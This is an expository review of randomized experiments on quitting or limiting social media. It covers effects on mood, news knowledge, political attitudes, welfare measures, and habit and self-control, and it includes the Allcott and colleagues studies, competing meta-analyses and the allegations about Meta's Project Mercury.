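Quitting Instagram improved mood most among women aged 18 to 24, by 0.111 SD (p = 0.002). In every other combination of age and sex, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits a long-standing public worry about Instagram and young women, but the evidence that the four groups differ from one another is weaker (p = 0.062). Quitting Facebook, by contrast, improved mood more among people aged 35 and over than among younger users (p = 0.046). The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few would look this strong by chance. The finding about young women is a good reason to run an experiment designed to test it.

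The 2020 study, with far more participants, found no reliable difference in gains between people who started in a better or a worse mood, which weakens the 2018 hint that less happy people gain more from quitting. It also found no reliable difference between heavier and lighter users, although heavier users gave up more time and should have gained more if each minute of use did some harm.

The gain in mood may also depend on when people quit. Mood in the comparison groups was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, and the researchers estimate that quitting offset more than half of that drop. Two findings suggest that the quitters were not just escaping political news. Politically active people should have gained the most if they were, but their gains were not reliably larger than anyone else's. Also, only about 6 percent of the content people viewed on Facebook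 in 2020 was about politics.

### Why pooled trials disagree

Most earlier trials were far smaller. Allcott and colleagues found seven randomized experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week, including their own 2018 study, and converted the results to a common scale. The 151-person study by Mosquera and colleagues (2020) found a gain of 0.02 SD from a week without Facebook, which could easily be chance. Morten Tromholt (2016) had 888 participants and reported one of the larger gains. The largest, 0.47 SD, came from Jeffrey Lambert and colleagues (2022), who asked 140 people to give up social media for a week. The average of all seven, weighted by precision, is 0.11 SD. It excludes the trial by Melissa Hunt and colleagues (2018), who limited social media use instead of stopping it, but they also reported less loneliness and depression.

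An average of small trials probably overstates the effect. In a simple comparison between two groups of 70, a difference has to exceed about 0.33 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, every such trial with a significant positive result overestimates it more than fivefold, and journals are more likely to publish that trial than one that found nothing. Researchers wrote an analysis plan beforehand for only two of the seven experiments. Still, Lambert and colleagues had people give up social media in general, which may improve mood more than giving up one platform and switching to another.

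Meta-analyses of the trials have reached conflicting conclusions. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, found no significant effect on mental health. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), a preregistered review, found no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction when people quit, as PsyPost reported in *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. Four weeks off did no more good than one. But *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions are providing mental health benefits* (2025) reports a significant improvement of 0.156 standard deviations. It recommends breaks of at least a week and tentatively suggests about three weeks.

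Part of the disagreement is about whether to separate short breaks from long ones. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a post on the blog Shores of Academia, objects that Ferguson ignored both the length of the breaks and the kind of outcome. On the post's reading of the data, giving up social media appears harmful only in short trials that did not measure mental health, because people in the first days of a break are going through withdrawal. If a weekend off made people feel 0.15 SD worse and three weeks off made them feel 0.15 SD better, an equal mix of the two kinds of trial would average zero.

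Withdrawal would explain the conflict, but the evidence for it is thin. The abstinence review covered breaks from one day to nearly a month and found that length made no difference, and the daily text messages from 2018 showed no early dip in mood. The suggestion that three weeks is ideal comes from fitting a curve to 19 studies, a small number for locating a peak.

The reviews also combine different treatments and outcomes. Ferguson pooled trials in which people cut down with trials in which they quit, and used a single combined measure of mental health. Leaving Facebook for Instagram, giving up every platform and setting a daily limit are different treatments, and there may be no single effect for a meta-analysis to estimate. "No significant effect" can mean that the effect is zero or that the trials were too few and too varied to detect it. The largest experiment found an effect of 0.06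 SD, so the second reading is at least as plausible.

In an average of all the trials weighted by precision, the 2020 Facebook estimate would count for six or seven times as much as the 2018 one, and for far more than a trial with 150 people. It is better evidence about the effect of quitting Facebook alone than any pool of small studies. The pooled trials are more useful for questions it did not test, such as what happens when people give up all their platforms at once.

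A much larger trial of that broader question is under way. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their time on social media for two weeks. Well-being is one of four main outcomes, and they will test whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. Most existing evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Nature* has accepted the paper in principle based on its methods, so it should be published even if the researchers find no effect. By December 2025 they had run pilots with 894 people in three countries, but they withheld the results so that academics and the public can first predict the outcome of the full study. They planned to collect data throughout 2026, followed by another round of peer review, so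 results are unlikely before 2027.

### Project Mercury

Meta also began its own deactivation study, and American school districts that are suing the company allege that it stopped the work because it disliked the results. Their law firm, Motley Rice, made the allegation in a filing that became public in less redacted form in November 2025, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management reported on it. According to the filing, Meta researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on "Project Mercury" and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then allegedly called off further work and attributed the findings to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One staff researcher objected that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping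 quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (Firstpost, 2025) reports his argument that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Legal Reader quotes him as saying that the study was a pilot designed to overcome such expectations, and that Meta ended the project when the pilot failed to do so.

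The problem Stone describes is real and affects every experiment of this kind, including the one in 2018. Drug trials deal with expectations by giving half the patients a placebo, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. The 2020 election study had everyone quit for at least a week, which helps only a little, because people who stay off for six weeks may expect more from it than people who stay off for one. Expectations could therefore have produced some or all of the gain in Project Mercury, and the same is true of the 2020 study, which Meta helped to run and publish. No experiment can show whether this problem was why Meta stopped Project Mercury.

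The filing quotes passages that give the direction of the effect but not its size, so Project Mercury adds little to what the published experiments show about mood. It matters more to the legal question of what Meta knew and whom it told. The filing alleges that Meta told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The internal documents behind the filing were not public in November 2025, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

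Other cases against Meta have since reached verdicts or settlements, though these do not establish whether the method of a 2020 pilot study was sound. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old plaintiff's mental health and awarded $6 million (Yuan, *Zuckerberg testimony not convincing, juror says in Calif. social media trial*, 2026). In August Meta settled with California and other states for $17 billion and promised changes to its platforms (Los Angeles Times, *What Meta’s $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media*, 2026). The company maintains that it took steps to protect young users. Other recently unredacted documents describe Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health (Law360, *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*).

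A New Mexico case bears more directly on what continued use can show. The judge told the jury to count the people under 18 in the state who had used Meta's platform because they did not know the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records this verdict and the judge's own finding that problematic social media use is one cause of a youth mental health crisis in the state. The jury's count is in effect an estimate of how many young people used the platform without making an informed choice, but it is a legal judgment and not a measurement. The 2020 experiment cannot be used to check it because all its participants were adults.

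### Too small to matter?

An effect of 0.060 SD would move a Facebook user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was 0.038 points on the five-point scale, as if about 4 people in 100 went from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often" and the other 96 stayed the same.

Allcott and colleagues also compare the gain with the effect of psychological treatment. A meta-analysis of 419 trials by Joep van Agteren and colleagues found that psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. The gain from quitting Facebook was 22 percent of that, and the gain from quitting Instagram was 15 percent (the working paper prints these figures in the wrong order). In the 2018 experiment, the comparable figure for Facebook was 25 to 40 percent.

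Ferguson thinks effects of this size are too small to take seriously. He told Nicastro for *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) that a psychological effect should reach 0.21 SD before anyone treats it as more than noise, and that people would not notice an effect below 0.41 SD in their lives. He argues that with a large enough sample, a high proportion of "nonsense relationships" become statistically significant. He adds that the three mood questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety.

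The 0.41 threshold is so demanding that the average psychological intervention would fail it too. The argument about noise works better against surveys, where a larger sample only makes a misleading correlation look more certain. In a randomized experiment the noise is chance, which is very unlikely to explain the Facebook result. But a large sample doesn't remove every bias. If participants' expectations added 0.05 SD to their answers, they would do so at any sample size, and would account for almost all of the Facebook effect. The quitters also earned $125 more than the comparison group, which may have cheered some of them up. So Nicastro goes too far in reporting that the study "found little evidence" of harm from social media, but an effect this small could come largely from biases that nobody can rule out.

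This objection applies less to the comparison with therapy, because people in therapy also know they are being treated and usually expect it to help. If expectations inflate both figures, the ratio between them may still be about right. Deleting an app would then provide about a fifth of the benefit of therapy, which would be notable for something that requires no therapist or waiting list.

Participants wanted money to quit, and the study included only people who would do it for $25 a week. If someone asks for $150 to give up Facebook for six weeks and then feels slightly better without it, she either misjudged how the break would affect her or wanted compensation for something other than her mood.

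The economist Tyler Cowen favors the second explanation. In *Is this a lot or a little?* on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asks what is wrong with the simple idea that Facebook and Instagram help people stay in touch with friends and express their opinions, while causing a "very modest annoyance". The mood results are consistent with that idea, but they are hard to reconcile with another defense of continued use, that people go back to Facebook because it leaves them in a better mood than whatever they would do instead. If going back is good for them, the benefit must be something that questions about happiness, depression and anxiety don't measure.

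## News knowledge, and which measure of welfare should count

Facebook may benefit people in ways that questions about mood miss. News knowledge is the easiest of these possible benefits to test, because researchers can check what people know directly. People who quit Facebook in the 2018 experiment followed the news less and did slightly worse on a news quiz. The 2020 election study repeated the test with far more people, and other teams have run similar experiments in Bosnia, Cyprus, France and Brazil. People who quit Facebook mostly ended up a little less informed. Whether they were also better off depends on how much weight to give being informed relative to feeling better.

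### What quitters missed in 2020

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested participants' knowledge with three sets of questions. One covered the candidates' policies. Another mixed real news events with plausible invented ones, and the third mixed true statements with false stories then circulating about subjects such as COVID-19 and fraudulent ballots.

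Averaged over all three, quitting Facebook lowered knowledge by 0.033 SD, which could be due to chance. Quitting Instagram had no detectable effect. But the Facebook average combines two opposing results. Knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 SD, which remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. The ability to tell true statements from misinformation rose by 0.042 SD, which is not significant after that correction.

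People who quit Facebook were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court, or that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They were also less likely to believe three false claims, including one that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots. Their belief in the true statements did not change, so they had not just become more doubtful about everything. If the drop in false beliefs is real, using Facebook increases both people's knowledge of the news and their belief in false claims.

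These effects are small. College graduates in the comparison groups scored 0.54 SD higher on recent news than other participants, and quitting Facebook lowered scores by less than a fifth of that gap. People who quit did little to replace the news they had been getting from Facebook. They spent about one more minute a day on news apps, but reported getting political information from television and online outlets slightly less often than the comparison group. One explanation is that people see much of what these outlets publish through Facebook.

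### Fewer petitions, the same turnout

Quitting also lowered an index of political participation, by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. This is partly mechanical, since people who leave Facebook have one less place to post. Voter turnout did not change, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. They checked turnout against state voting records, which avoids the false claims of voting that turned up in 2018.

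The effects on polarization were close to zero. Affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, fell by about 0.03 SD for both platforms, and neither result was significant after correction. Quitting did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer on policy issues either, although it had done so in 2018. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a presidential election may surround people with so much political argument that removing one source makes little difference. They also found no effect on whether participants thought the election was legitimate, except that Facebook use seemed to make heavy users trust it less.

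The most surprising result is that people who quit Facebook reported slightly fewer votes for Donald Trump, equivalent to 1.3 percent of his voters switching to Joe Biden. This effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance and is larger than one would expect from the tiny, nonsignificant change in participants' opinions of Trump, so it may well be due to chance.

### A week off Facebook in Bosnia

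In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 556 Facebook users either to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019 or to carry on as usual. Bosnians commemorate the Srebrenica genocide during that week. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys there in 1995.

People who quit scored 0.27 SD lower on a quiz of eight headlines and reported 0.37 SD less anxiety. Their overall well-being improved by a marginally significant 0.18 SD. The pattern resembles the American one, but both effects are larger. A week gives people little time to find other sources of news, and the researchers had selected people who followed at least one news or political page and rarely used Twitter or Reddit, so these participants had more news to lose than most. The content they avoided that week was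 probably also more distressing than usual.

Quitters' regard for other ethnic groups was 0.24 SD lower, though Asimovic and colleagues had expected it to be higher. In an unplanned analysis, they found this effect only among people in the less ethnically mixed towns. Quitters reported spending more time with friends and family, and in a town where nearly everyone belongs to the same group, Facebook may be one of the few places to hear from people from other groups.

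That explanation is plausible, but the result is fragile. Sixty percent of the people told to deactivate finished the study, compared with 75 percent of those who kept their accounts. The two groups looked similar on measured characteristics but may have differed on others. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect on attitudes to the other ethnic group. Anxiety fell again, but the evidence for a loss of news knowledge was only suggestive and came from one of the samples.

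### News that finds people

An experiment during the 2022 French presidential election helps explain why quitters know less. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, offered €80 to people who would deactivate Facebook for several weeks. By the end, quitters felt slightly better and knew less about political news, but just as much about sports and entertainment. They were no better or worse at rejecting false headlines. The researchers suggest that Facebook brings political news to people who would not look for it. Sports knowledge may not have fallen because fans presumably follow the results without Facebook.

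Some of the quitters also received four messages with advice, such as checking information against several sources and looking for news offline. They did better on political headlines halfway through the study, but this advantage had disappeared by the end. They still spent less time on the news than people who had kept Facebook, so the advice did not lead them to replace the news they had given up.

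Arceneaux and colleagues then averaged their results with those of earlier experiments. On average, quitting Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 SD, lowered knowledge of political news by 0.09 SD and had no effect on polarization. The French results may understate the effects of actually quitting, because little more than a third of the people assigned to quit reported staying off Facebook completely.

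### Fewer rumors on WhatsApp

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder intervention than deactivation in Brazil. For three weeks before the 2022 presidential election, randomly chosen WhatsApp users turned off automatic downloads of images, videos and audio, the form in which most rumors spread on the app. They kept their accounts and could still send and receive text. More than 700 people took part.

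People who had turned off the downloads remembered seeing fewer of the false rumors that had circulated before the election, by 0.38 SD. They also remembered less true news, though that drop was much smaller. On average, they were no better at judging which rumors were false, and their polarization and well-being did not change. People don't necessarily believe the rumors they see, so seeing fewer of them does not necessarily make people better informed.

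The average also combines opposite effects on different users. Users who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumors, while those who had rarely received any became worse. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* therefore can't support a general claim that WhatsApp makes people better or worse informed.

A later preprint, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, reports experiments in Brazil, India and South Africa in which people avoided multimedia on WhatsApp or limited their use of the app to ten minutes a day for four weeks. They saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil arguments but kept up less well with political news. Their political attitudes did not change, and this time they reported better well-being.

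### Mood and money

Suppose a month without Facebook makes someone a little happier and a little less informed. We could judge whether she is better off in at least four ways: by her mood, by the price she puts on access, by her own opinion after trying the month, and by goods such as being informed, regardless of how they affect her mood.

In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished between an outcome's decision utility, which is the weight it has in a person's choices, and its experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. Mood questions attempt to measure experienced utility. Their main advantage is that people can report how they feel without predicting anything. A user's report that she feels low is hard to dispute, even though she may be wrong about whether Facebook will cheer her up.

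A user's account of how she felt over the past month is easier to dispute than her account of how she feels now, because memory can distort it. Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished feelings that people report at the time from those they remember later. This difference may explain why the gain in mood in the 2018 deactivation experiment was clear in the final survey but not in the daily text messages. But even a perfect record of a user's feelings would leave out the other things she cares about. For example, she may prefer to know that a friend is ill even if the news makes her sad, but a measure of mood would count the news as a loss.

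A price measures decision utility. The best argument for using it is that it can include everything a user gets from Facebook, such as news, jokes and family photographs, and that she decides how much each matters. With the BDM method, she can also lose money by misstating it. But a price is only as accurate as her beliefs about what she is valuing, and it depends heavily on how researchers ask for it.

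In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of Americans. He asked some people the most they would pay to use various platforms for a month and others the least they would accept to stop. The median answers from users of five of the nine platforms were as follows.

| Platform | Would pay to use it | Would ask to stop |
|---|---|---|
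| Facebook | $5 | $99 |
| LinkedIn | $8 | $99 |
| Snapchat | $5 | $100 |
| WhatsApp | $10 | $100 |
| YouTube | $5 | $88 |

For most goods, people ask about twice as much to give them up as they would pay for them, but for Facebook they asked about twenty times as much. Someone who spends an hour a day on Facebook and would pay $5 a month for it values her time there at about 17 cents an hour.

Sunstein suggests that social media may be a "Wasting Time Good", his term for something people choose to use but consider, on reflection, more or less worthless. They may use it out of habit and think they would be at least as well off doing something else. He excludes wasted time that people don't regret, such as an idle evening that leaves them rested, and expects they would happily pay for such time.

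The survey is weak evidence for this appealing idea. Sunstein himself points out that people who have always used Facebook for free may answer "$0" to protest against a fee. Users who could switch to another free app also have little reason to pay for any particular one, even if they enjoy it. This can't explain the whole gap, because the same alternatives should also make them willing to accept less money to leave. Neither of the survey's two questions was about whether people regretted the time they spent.

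The asking prices are no more convincing. Sunstein argues that asking people what they would pay makes them think of what else they could buy, while asking what compensation they would want may not. Users also wanted almost exactly the same amount to give up LinkedIn as to give up Snapchat or WhatsApp, which is odd. The answers look more like a round number that seemed reasonable for giving up an app than like separate valuations. The question was also hypothetical, so these users had no money at stake, unlike the participants in 2018.

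Dollar valuations are therefore useful for comparing people who answered the same question, but they don't reliably establish how much a free product is worth. An estimate of consumer surplus would be about twenty times larger if an economist valued Facebook at $99 per user instead of $5, and nothing in the survey shows which figure is closer to the truth.

### The verdict afterwards, and being informed

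Asking users to judge a month off after it ends avoids the main problem with each of these measures. They don't have to predict what the month will be like, and they can take into account whatever they missed, so their judgment comes closest to considered welfare. Its weakness is that users give up nothing by approving, and in 2018 many approved of even a single day off.

People's later behavior is harder to dismiss. In the 2020 study, Meta's records show that in the weeks after the payments ended, Facebook quitters spent 23 percent less time on the platform than the comparison group, and Instagram quitters spent 15 percent less. The Facebook figure is close to the self-reported one from 2018. Quitters in 2020 also had slightly less trust than before in political information on the platform they had left, while their trust in the other platform did not change. Allcott and colleagues suggest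 that time away may have made them more aware of how much poor information they had been seeing. Still, people can use an app less because they have decided it is not good enough or because they have lost the habit.

One can also count being informed as good in itself, even if it makes people sad. The best argument for this is that most people would not want to be happy only because they were uninformed. Citizens who know what their government is doing may also benefit others, and neither a user's mood nor the payment she would require to deactivate her account includes that benefit.

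It is hard to decide which knowledge should count and how much. A quiz on recent headlines gives the same credit for knowing about a kidnapping plot as for knowing that Pope Francis had voiced support for same-sex civil unions. In the 2020 experiment, quitting lowered news knowledge by an estimated 0.098 SD and improved rejection of misinformation by an estimated 0.042 SD. The experiment can't determine how to weight these effects. Quitting leaves people less informed if the two measures count equally, but better informed if a false belief is three times as bad as a missed headline and the gain is real.

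### Two users who stay

Facebook might make a woman slightly sadder but better informed. She has tried a month without it, knows about both effects, and prefers to keep her account. A man might also be slightly sadder because of Facebook but learn no more from it than he would elsewhere. He has never tried a month without it, yet he still asks $100 to give it up for that long.

| Measure | Her use of Facebook | His use of Facebook |
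|---|---|---|
| Mood | bad for her | bad for him |
| Price | good for her | good for him |
| Verdict after a month off | good for her | unknown |
| Being informed | good for her | no difference |

Only someone who thinks mood is all that matters can say the woman is making a mistake, and she has considered and rejected that view. Other people make similar choices. In a 2012 survey, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier. The answers usually matched, but in some cases people chose the option they expected to make them less happy. Wrong predictions can't explain these choices, because people expected to be less happy and accepted it.

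Her choice could still rest on an error if she overestimates how much she learns, which would be easy to do when the average effect is so small. She might also be better off with a newspaper subscription if it gave her the same news without the sadness. The French experiment suggests that many people who leave Facebook would not replace the news they lose, so they would have to give up some knowledge to feel better.

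The man is harder to judge. He resembles the quitters who puzzle Sunstein because they apparently felt better during their month off but still wanted a substantial payment for another one. Sunstein puts the median at about $86, which looks like the original median of $100 minus the 14 percent by which average prices fell, though the puzzle doesn't depend much on the exact figure.

He offers several possible answers, only one of which clearly involves a mistake about Facebook. Quitters may have misjudged Facebook's effect on them because they didn't notice that they felt better or didn't connect it with the break. This is plausible because the improvement was less than 0.1 SD. They may instead have started from the price they had named a month earlier and adjusted it too little, which would make the price a flawed measure. They may have wanted to do what everyone around them was doing, even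 if it somewhat worsened their mood. Or they may value things that mood questions don't cover, such as contact with friends and family.

The man's $100 is compatible with all of these, so one has to ask him what he would miss. If he says Facebook keeps him informed or cheers him up, he is mistaken, because in his case it does neither. If he says it is how he hears from his brother, and that is true, then his price and his mood conflict only because he wants something besides happiness. He might also say he wishes he used it less, in which case the $100 may accurately predict how hard he would find it to stop but be a poor guide to what he would choose on reflection.

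Suppose a user asks for $100 to give up Facebook. A month off would test his answer. If he then asked for less because he had missed less than he expected, he had overvalued Facebook. If he still asked for $100 and could explain what he had missed, there would be little reason to overrule him.

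## Habit, self-control and mistaken predictions

A person may use an app more than she would think good for her on reflection, for three reasons. She may have formed a habit, so that using the app today makes her want to use it more tomorrow. She may have a self-control problem and use it more in the moment than she would have chosen beforehand, even if she knows exactly what it is worth to her. She can also wrongly predict what life without the app would be like. Participants in the 2018 experiment seem to have done this, since they asked for less money to stay off it after a month away. Self-control problems and wrong predictions are errors by definition, but a habit need not be one.

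### Habits that people foresee

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described a user who knows that an hour of use today will make her want more tomorrow, and who takes this into account when deciding how much to use today. For example, a beginner at the piano practices dull scales because she expects to enjoy playing later. She keeps playing partly out of habit, but the fact that she continues is still good evidence that the piano benefits her. Economists have applied the same reasoning to cigarettes.

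Researchers can test whether people foresee their habits by looking at how they respond to news of a future price increase. If a smoker hears that cigarettes will cost more next month and foresees her habit, she starts cutting down now, because a weaker habit will make it easier to smoke less then. If she overlooks the habit, she waits until the price goes up.

### Paying people to cut down

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) reports a version of this test on phone apps. The researchers recruited American adults under 65 through advertisements that did not mention phones or social media, and analyzed the 1,933 who completed the study between March and July 2020. Every participant installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen, so the researchers did not have to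 rely on participants' memories.

"Digital Addiction" focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. The paper labels all of this social media in its headline result, although some of the browsing must have been something else.

The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use of the apps over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for each hour of use avoided. Three weeks before the bonus period began, all participants learned whether they would be offered the bonus.

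The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while it lasted. In the three weeks after it ended, the people who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. So the apps are habit-forming, at least in the sense that using them less for a while makes people use them less later.

Participants predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, which was nearly right, and that part of the reduction would outlast the payments. Allcott and colleagues calculate that people who fully took the habit into account would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day in the run-up to the bonus. But participants cut theirs by only 5 minutes a day over the whole run-up, and by only 2 in its second half, when foresight should have had the most effect. They had no reason to keep their use high before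 the bonus began, since the researchers had already set the baseline for measuring reductions.

Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about the habit but act as if they were not paying attention to it. They treat this as a form of projection bias, the tendency to judge one's future tastes as if they would stay the same. People predicted their future minutes of use well, so the error was in not using what they knew.

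People who overlook a habit can do too little of something as well as too much. Someone who ignores that practice makes the piano more enjoyable will practice too little. Likewise, a user who ignores her scrolling habit will scroll too little if scrolling tonight only makes tomorrow's scrolling more fun, but too much if it also makes the rest of her life duller. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it used minutes of use to measure how past use changes the desire for more, and minutes don't measure how past use affects people in other ways.

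### Letting people set limits

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants an extra Phone Dashboard feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and when the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could override the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not override it at all.

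Participants were not paid to set limits on their own use, but 89 percent set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks. A person who always does what she planned has no reason to pay for fewer options, so this is good evidence that many participants expected to be tempted.

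Participants slightly underestimated how much the apps would tempt them. Those with neither the bonus nor the limits used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted. They repeated this error in survey after survey, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average use and paid them for accurate predictions.

Both treatments reduced reports of compulsive use, such as losing sleep because of phone use or using the phone for longer than intended. The bonus also raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

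### The habit stock and the temptation term

To estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues need a model. They treat habit as a stock, *s*, that use builds up and time wears down. If *x* is use in the current three-week period, then

next period's *s* = ρ × (*s* + *x*)

where ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that old use matters for longer. They estimate it at about 0.3.

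Suppose that a woman would use the apps for 80 minutes a day if she had no habit, and that each minute of habit stock adds one minute of use. If ρ is 0.3, she settles at 140 minutes a day with a stock of 60, because 0.3 × (60 + 140) keeps the stock at 60. In period 1 only, someone pays her enough to cut her use by 60 minutes a day.

| Period | Habit stock | Minutes a day | Drop from 140 | Drop in the experiment |
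|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (paid) | 60 | 80 | 60 | 56 |
| 2 (unpaid) | 42 | 122 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 (unpaid) | 49 | 129 | 11 | 12 |

She enters period 2 with a stock of 0.3 × (60 + 80) = 42, so she uses the apps for 80 + 42 = 122 minutes, although nobody is paying her any more. Her stock then recovers to 0.3 × (42 + 122), or about 49, and her use drifts back towards 140. Allcott and colleagues estimated ρ from these same drops, so the close match with the experiment does not confirm the model.

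Temptation enters separately. If *u*(*x*) is what *x* hours on the apps are worth to her when she plans ahead, then in the moment she chooses as if they were worth

*u*(*x*) + γ*x*

where γ (gamma) is the strength of temptation in dollars per hour. If γ is zero, she does what she planned. The larger it is, the more she exceeds her plan. Becker and Murphy's user is the special case in which γ is zero and she gives the habit her full attention.

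The two treatments together give an estimate of γ. A bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 0.93 hours a day, so it would take about $2.68 an hour to reduce it by a full hour. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24 minutes, or 0.405 hours, a day. A bonus of 0.405 × $2.68, or $1.09 an hour, would have had the same effect. If the limits removed all temptation, γ is therefore $1.09 an hour. By the same conversion, the 6-minute error in people's predictions is equivalent to 27 cents an hour, so they underestimated temptation by about a quarter.

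### How 24 minutes become 31 percent

If temptation disappeared for good, people would use the apps less in the first few weeks, which would weaken their habits and reduce their use further. In the model, the initial reduction of 24 minutes grows to 48 once habits have settled. Dividing 48 by 153 gives the paper's headline estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

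The experiment measured only about half of those 48 minutes, and the rest comes from the model. If the habit equation were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks. The estimated values imply a rise from 24 minutes to about 33 in the second three weeks and more than 40 in the last three. Instead, the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, or that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits. If motivation faded, the true long-run figure could still be 31 percent, but the experiment provides little direct evidence for this.

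Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. One is that the limits removed all temptation, but participants often overrode the limits they set, which would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations give larger effects, as does weighting the sample to resemble American adults more closely.

However, the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably made the limits more effective. People also moved about 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps on the same phone, so they gained less than 22 minutes of free time.

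The model also assumes that the amount of use people plan is the right amount. If a woman plans a quiet evening but spends an hour chatting with old friends online, the model counts that hour as overuse, even though her plan may have been the mistake. People with access to limits became more likely to say that their phones made their lives better, which is some evidence that participants endorsed their own plans. The 16 percent reduction is therefore the better-supported figure, and 31 percent is a reasonable guess about the long run.

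### What the rest of the use shows

Even if the 31 percent estimate is right, people would still spend about 105 minutes a day on these apps without self-control problems. Anyone who defends use as evidence of value can fairly say that most use would remain, and that the minutes people would give up are the ones they value least. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at only 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would pay for the limits. This calculation uses the measured 24 minutes a day and an average loss of half of $1.09 an hour, because the loss rises from almost nothing for the first excess minute to the full rate for the last.

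In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) scale the loss up to about $20 billion a year for American social media users. They compare it with estimates of consumer surplus that run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for individual platforms. Those estimates have serious problems, but Allcott and his coauthors are right to stress that people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it, just as someone who eats too much at dinner is usually better off than if she had skipped it.

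But this defense is limited, because the 105 minutes are what would remain after removing only one kind of error. They could still include use by people who wrongly predict what life would be like without the apps, or who use them only because their friends do. The model also can't be used to value the habit's long-run effects, so Allcott and colleagues say they cannot do a full welfare analysis.

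People also differ widely in how much they overuse the apps, which an average does not show. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for about a quarter of participants (26 percent in the original paper, 22 percent in the brief) and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Retention would probably not distinguish these two groups.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, tested a broader change. They asked 467 iPhone users to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks but still allowed calls and texts. One group started immediately and the other started later. Participants could still go online on a computer.

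On average, well-being, mental health and attention all improved, and 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of the three. They spent more time seeing people in person, exercising and being in nature. In 2020, by contrast, people who quit Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps. People without internet on their phones have few other apps to use, which may be why their gains seem larger.

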